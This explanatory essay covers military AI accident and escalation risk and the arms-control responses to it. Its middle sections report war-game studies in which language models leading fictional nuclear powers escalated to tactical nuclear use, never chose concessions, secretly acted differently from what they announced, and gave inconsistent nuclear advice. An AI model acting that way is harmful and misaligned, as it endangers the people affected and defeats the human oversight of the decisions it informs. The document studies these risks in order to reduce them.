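| 1:00 | A's system responds to B's launch | 14 | 12 |
| 3:00 | The exchange continues | 30 | 25 |
| 5:00 | B's radars switch on | 62 | 52 |
| 5:02 | A's cyber agent disables the radars | 62 | 52 |

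B's leaders first hear that their radars have just gone dark and 62 drones are waiting offshore, which is how an attack might begin. A's leaders hear that missile batteries have targeted their aircraft. Both reports are accurate, and everything except one drone's navigation worked as designed.

If A flies *a* drones for each of B's, and B flies *b* for each of A's, the numbers keep growing when

a × b > 1

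Here the product is 1.44. A could test its software for years and miss the problem, because the result also depends on *b*, which B keeps secret. The program behind the 2010 flash crash had a similar flaw, since it sold in proportion to everyone else's trading.

A could still have prevented this crisis by itself. If it had set *a* at 0.8, the product would have been 0.96 and the numbers would have slowly fallen. If A had instead capped its own drones at 20, B would have stopped at 24.

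Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, predicted accidents from such interactions in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek military superiority, but denies that superiority brings security. Deterrence can discourage deliberate attacks but not accidents. New weapons also spread to other states, whose safety standards may be lower, and the effects of their accidents can cross borders. Danzig therefore wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems through agreed reporting, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

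However, making a weapon more reliable usually makes it more effective. If state A helped state B fix its drones' navigation, B's drones would stray less often in peacetime and hit more targets in a war. Danzig's argument is most convincing for help that prevents accidents without adding much military power, such as advice on preventing unauthorized firing.

### War games with language models

Researchers have begun to study how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game of each model against itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

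At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent included threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. An agency that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

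The simulation also included random accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the affected side knew it was an accident. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of this rule. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions the rule's design and how Payne interprets it. Since accidents could only escalate a crisis, the games can't show how often real accidents would do so. But they illustrate a real problem, because a state whose drone strays may be unable to convince its rival that it was a mistake.

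*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design that allowed many more trials. Researchers at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each resulting question to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

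The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The combined share of threats and use averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. That gap may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

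The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants their advice. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent some were nuclear and others were not. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce a very different recommendation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, because Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

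Other games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two AI-led nuclear states into a border crisis and expected them to escalate. The states staged nuclear demonstrations but at first avoided war. The experimenters then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

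This research began with models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended Rivera's method to more realistic conflicts and added measures of legal and moral risk.

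### What a simulation can show

A war game can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, and that changing the instructions makes that behaviour more common. Payne's results are a good reason for testers to add deadlines to their own tests. They do not mean that a real crisis involving AI has a 95 per cent chance of turning nuclear. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, which may well have encouraged it to attack.

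Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. Neither study tested whether a model's advice changes what a real leader does. A general might ignore a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or might find the threat easier to propose because the software had already recommended it. An agency could find out only by testing its own system with its own instructions, data and staff.

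Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games run with language models should not inform military planning or policy without an auditable case that this is safe. One reason is that the model may also act as referee. If it determines both a state's actions and their results, aggressive refereeing can create a crisis that the players did not choose. For now, Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in AI agents that influence decisions. That seems right, because a peaceful result proves very little, whereas a fault is worth investigating even if the game is unrealistic.

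### Human control of nuclear launch

States have responded to these dangers mostly with broad commitments.

| Norm | Who has joined | What it requires | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, in some form | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| 2023 Political Declaration | 58 states by late 2024, but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch systems off | Only from what states publish |
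| Military AI summits | About 60 states in 2024, and 35 in 2026 | General principles | Only from what states publish |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to the parent convention | Nothing new yet | There is no rule to check |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks, as proposed | Undecided |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan among the states that have made similar statements. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, are not on their list.

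The Biden–Xi statement set up no inspections, and secrecy makes this norm very hard to check. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, Perimeter could pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. This design kept humans in the loop, but the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War.

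The norm also barely covers the information that reaches the person in control. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more. A future system might combine many sensors into a single high-confidence warning. An officer with three minutes to respond would have less reason to doubt it, yet the norm would be met because a human would still control the launch.

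A conventional system could also start a nuclear crisis. In 2018 work for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, James Acton warned that "entanglement" raises the risk of nuclear use through miscalculation or accident (Carnegie 2018). Entanglement means that nuclear forces depend on satellites and communications that non-nuclear weapons threaten. If a cyber agent disabled a satellite that carried both ordinary military messages and nuclear warnings, the target state might think a nuclear attack was coming. An operating limit that forbids the agent from touching such satellites may therefore do as much good as a rule about launch.

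American lawmakers have tried to make the commitment binding. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and others would have banned spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The fiscal 2025 defence act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This is weaker than a spending ban. President Trump has since rescinded the Biden framework, which contained a more specific rule. A spending ban would at least give Congress's auditors spending records to examine, though a foreign government would still have to trust the auditors.

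### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers military AI in general, so, unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to decision-support systems such as Maven. Its signatories agree, among other things, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that engineers should be able to audit the systems, and that operators should be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

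The declaration is not legally binding, and each state judges its own compliance. A state could sign, test a targeting tool for one afternoon and call that adequate. An early draft included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out. Officials in a signatory's defence ministry can still cite the declaration when they ask for more testing, and allies can use it as a common list of questions to ask each other before they share a system.

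A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China joined a call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed document that about 60 states supported in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 states at the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits have kept officials talking, but support from the states with the most advanced systems has fallen as the documents have become more specific.

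### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

The talks with the best chance of producing binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block them.

A group of government experts had a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus," elements of a possible instrument (UN, 2025). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (UN transcript). In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed their appeal for prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, warning that the world was close to accepting "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

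At the review conference in November, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by 3:30.

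The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

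What a ban on autonomous weapons covers depends on how it defines them. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start, so the ban would not cover almost any drone with an off switch.

The majority of states could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus process. The UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to three. Governments also left the consensus process to write the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined those treaties, but the treaties still reduced the use of both weapons for many years by making them harder to buy, sell and defend in public. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly reduce exports, though it would probably do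 little to slow the three largest military powers.

Checking compliance would be harder than with landmines. An inspector can count mines but may not be able to tell by looking whether a drone can choose its own targets, and a software update could add or remove that ability overnight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It concludes that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement between states that used such models for military decisions. That goes too far, because states can also make agreements about conduct they can observe in each other.

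### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a broader agreement through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. In a speech published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

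The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so an agreement there would reach several states that stayed out of the Political Declaration. But the quickest way to get those states to accept it would be to exempt national security, as the EU's AI Act does. Incident disclosure is probably the provision most worth keeping for military systems. Even a promise to tell a neighbour within an hour that an autonomous craft had malfunctioned near its border would cover a case that broad principles do not.

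### Lessons from incidents at sea

The best precedent for such promises is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and to use agreed signals. Each navy also had to warn of dangerous exercises in advance, and the two navies met every year to review complaints.

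The agreement did not limit how many ships either side built or what weapons they carried. A captain could see a breach through binoculars, photograph it and send the evidence to the next annual meeting. Serious incidents became less common, though better political relations probably helped too. Some confrontations still occurred, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

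States could adapt several of its methods to autonomous systems.

**Incident hotlines.** The crisis in the strait example took five minutes, and leaders would not have had time to find an interpreter. The hotline would need to connect duty officers with authority to pause their own systems. Both sides would also have to answer it. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Drones could also send an automatic fault signal, but an attacker could fake one, so the other side should treat it as a reason to check, not as proof that the incident was an accident.

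**Notice of automated zones.** States already warn pilots and sailors about missile tests. They could also publish the areas and hours in which an automated defence may fire without a person approving each shot. This would help airliners most. A government might use such notices to claim waters that are not its own, so any agreement on these notices should state that they create no legal rights.

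**Agreed distances.** If a craft approaches at speed *v* and the people on the other side need *t* seconds to identify it and decide what to do, it should keep at least

d = v × t

away. At 20 metres a second, a fast uncrewed boat would need to stay 1.2 kilometres away to give a crew one minute. A drone at 50 metres a second would need three kilometres. The 1972 agreement set no fixed distance, because the two sides could not agree on one, but software can follow a number more easily than an instruction to be careful. For a missile, the distance would be too large to be practical.

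A light or radio signal could mark a craft as uncrewed and self-steering, so that other captains would not mistake its silence for hostility. An enemy who saw the signal would also know that destroying the craft kills nobody. That may encourage attacks, but the absence of deaths can make the response milder. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

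These measures are easier to check than rules about software, since radar can show whether a boat kept its distance. They are less suited to cyber agents, which have no visible position and whose origin is often hidden. Rivals may be able to agree only on a hotline for cyber incidents and a private list of networks, such as nuclear warning systems, that neither side will target.

### If rivals break the rules

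The strongest objection to norms between states is that a rival will sign one, ignore it and win, because speed is an advantage in combat. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) notes that Chinese military academics have written about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. If one side reaches that point first, the other may have to follow or lose.

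Suppose a state that holds back loses 5 units of military advantage but avoids 3 units of harm from its own accidents, and avoids another 4 if its rival also holds back. If both hold back, each is 2 units better off than if neither did. If only one holds back, it is 2 units worse off and its rival is 4 units better off. Each state therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an agreement will last only if they can detect cheating and respond to it. A ban on weapons that choose targets under jamming probably fits this case, because states would give up a lot of military power and compliance would be very hard to check.

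But if a state gives up only 2 units through restraint, it still gains 1 overall, even when its rival does not hold back. This may be true of a cap on drone responses or a rule that keeps cyber agents away from nuclear warning satellites. Carnegie likewise urges states to take unilateral steps against entanglement without delay. States can adopt such measures without trusting their rivals, and waiting for a treaty prolongs a danger they could already reduce.

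In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevented anyone from using them without a code. It did not need Soviet agreement, because the locks protected it from its own accidents and from rogue officers. In 1962 American officials described the idea publicly, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it.
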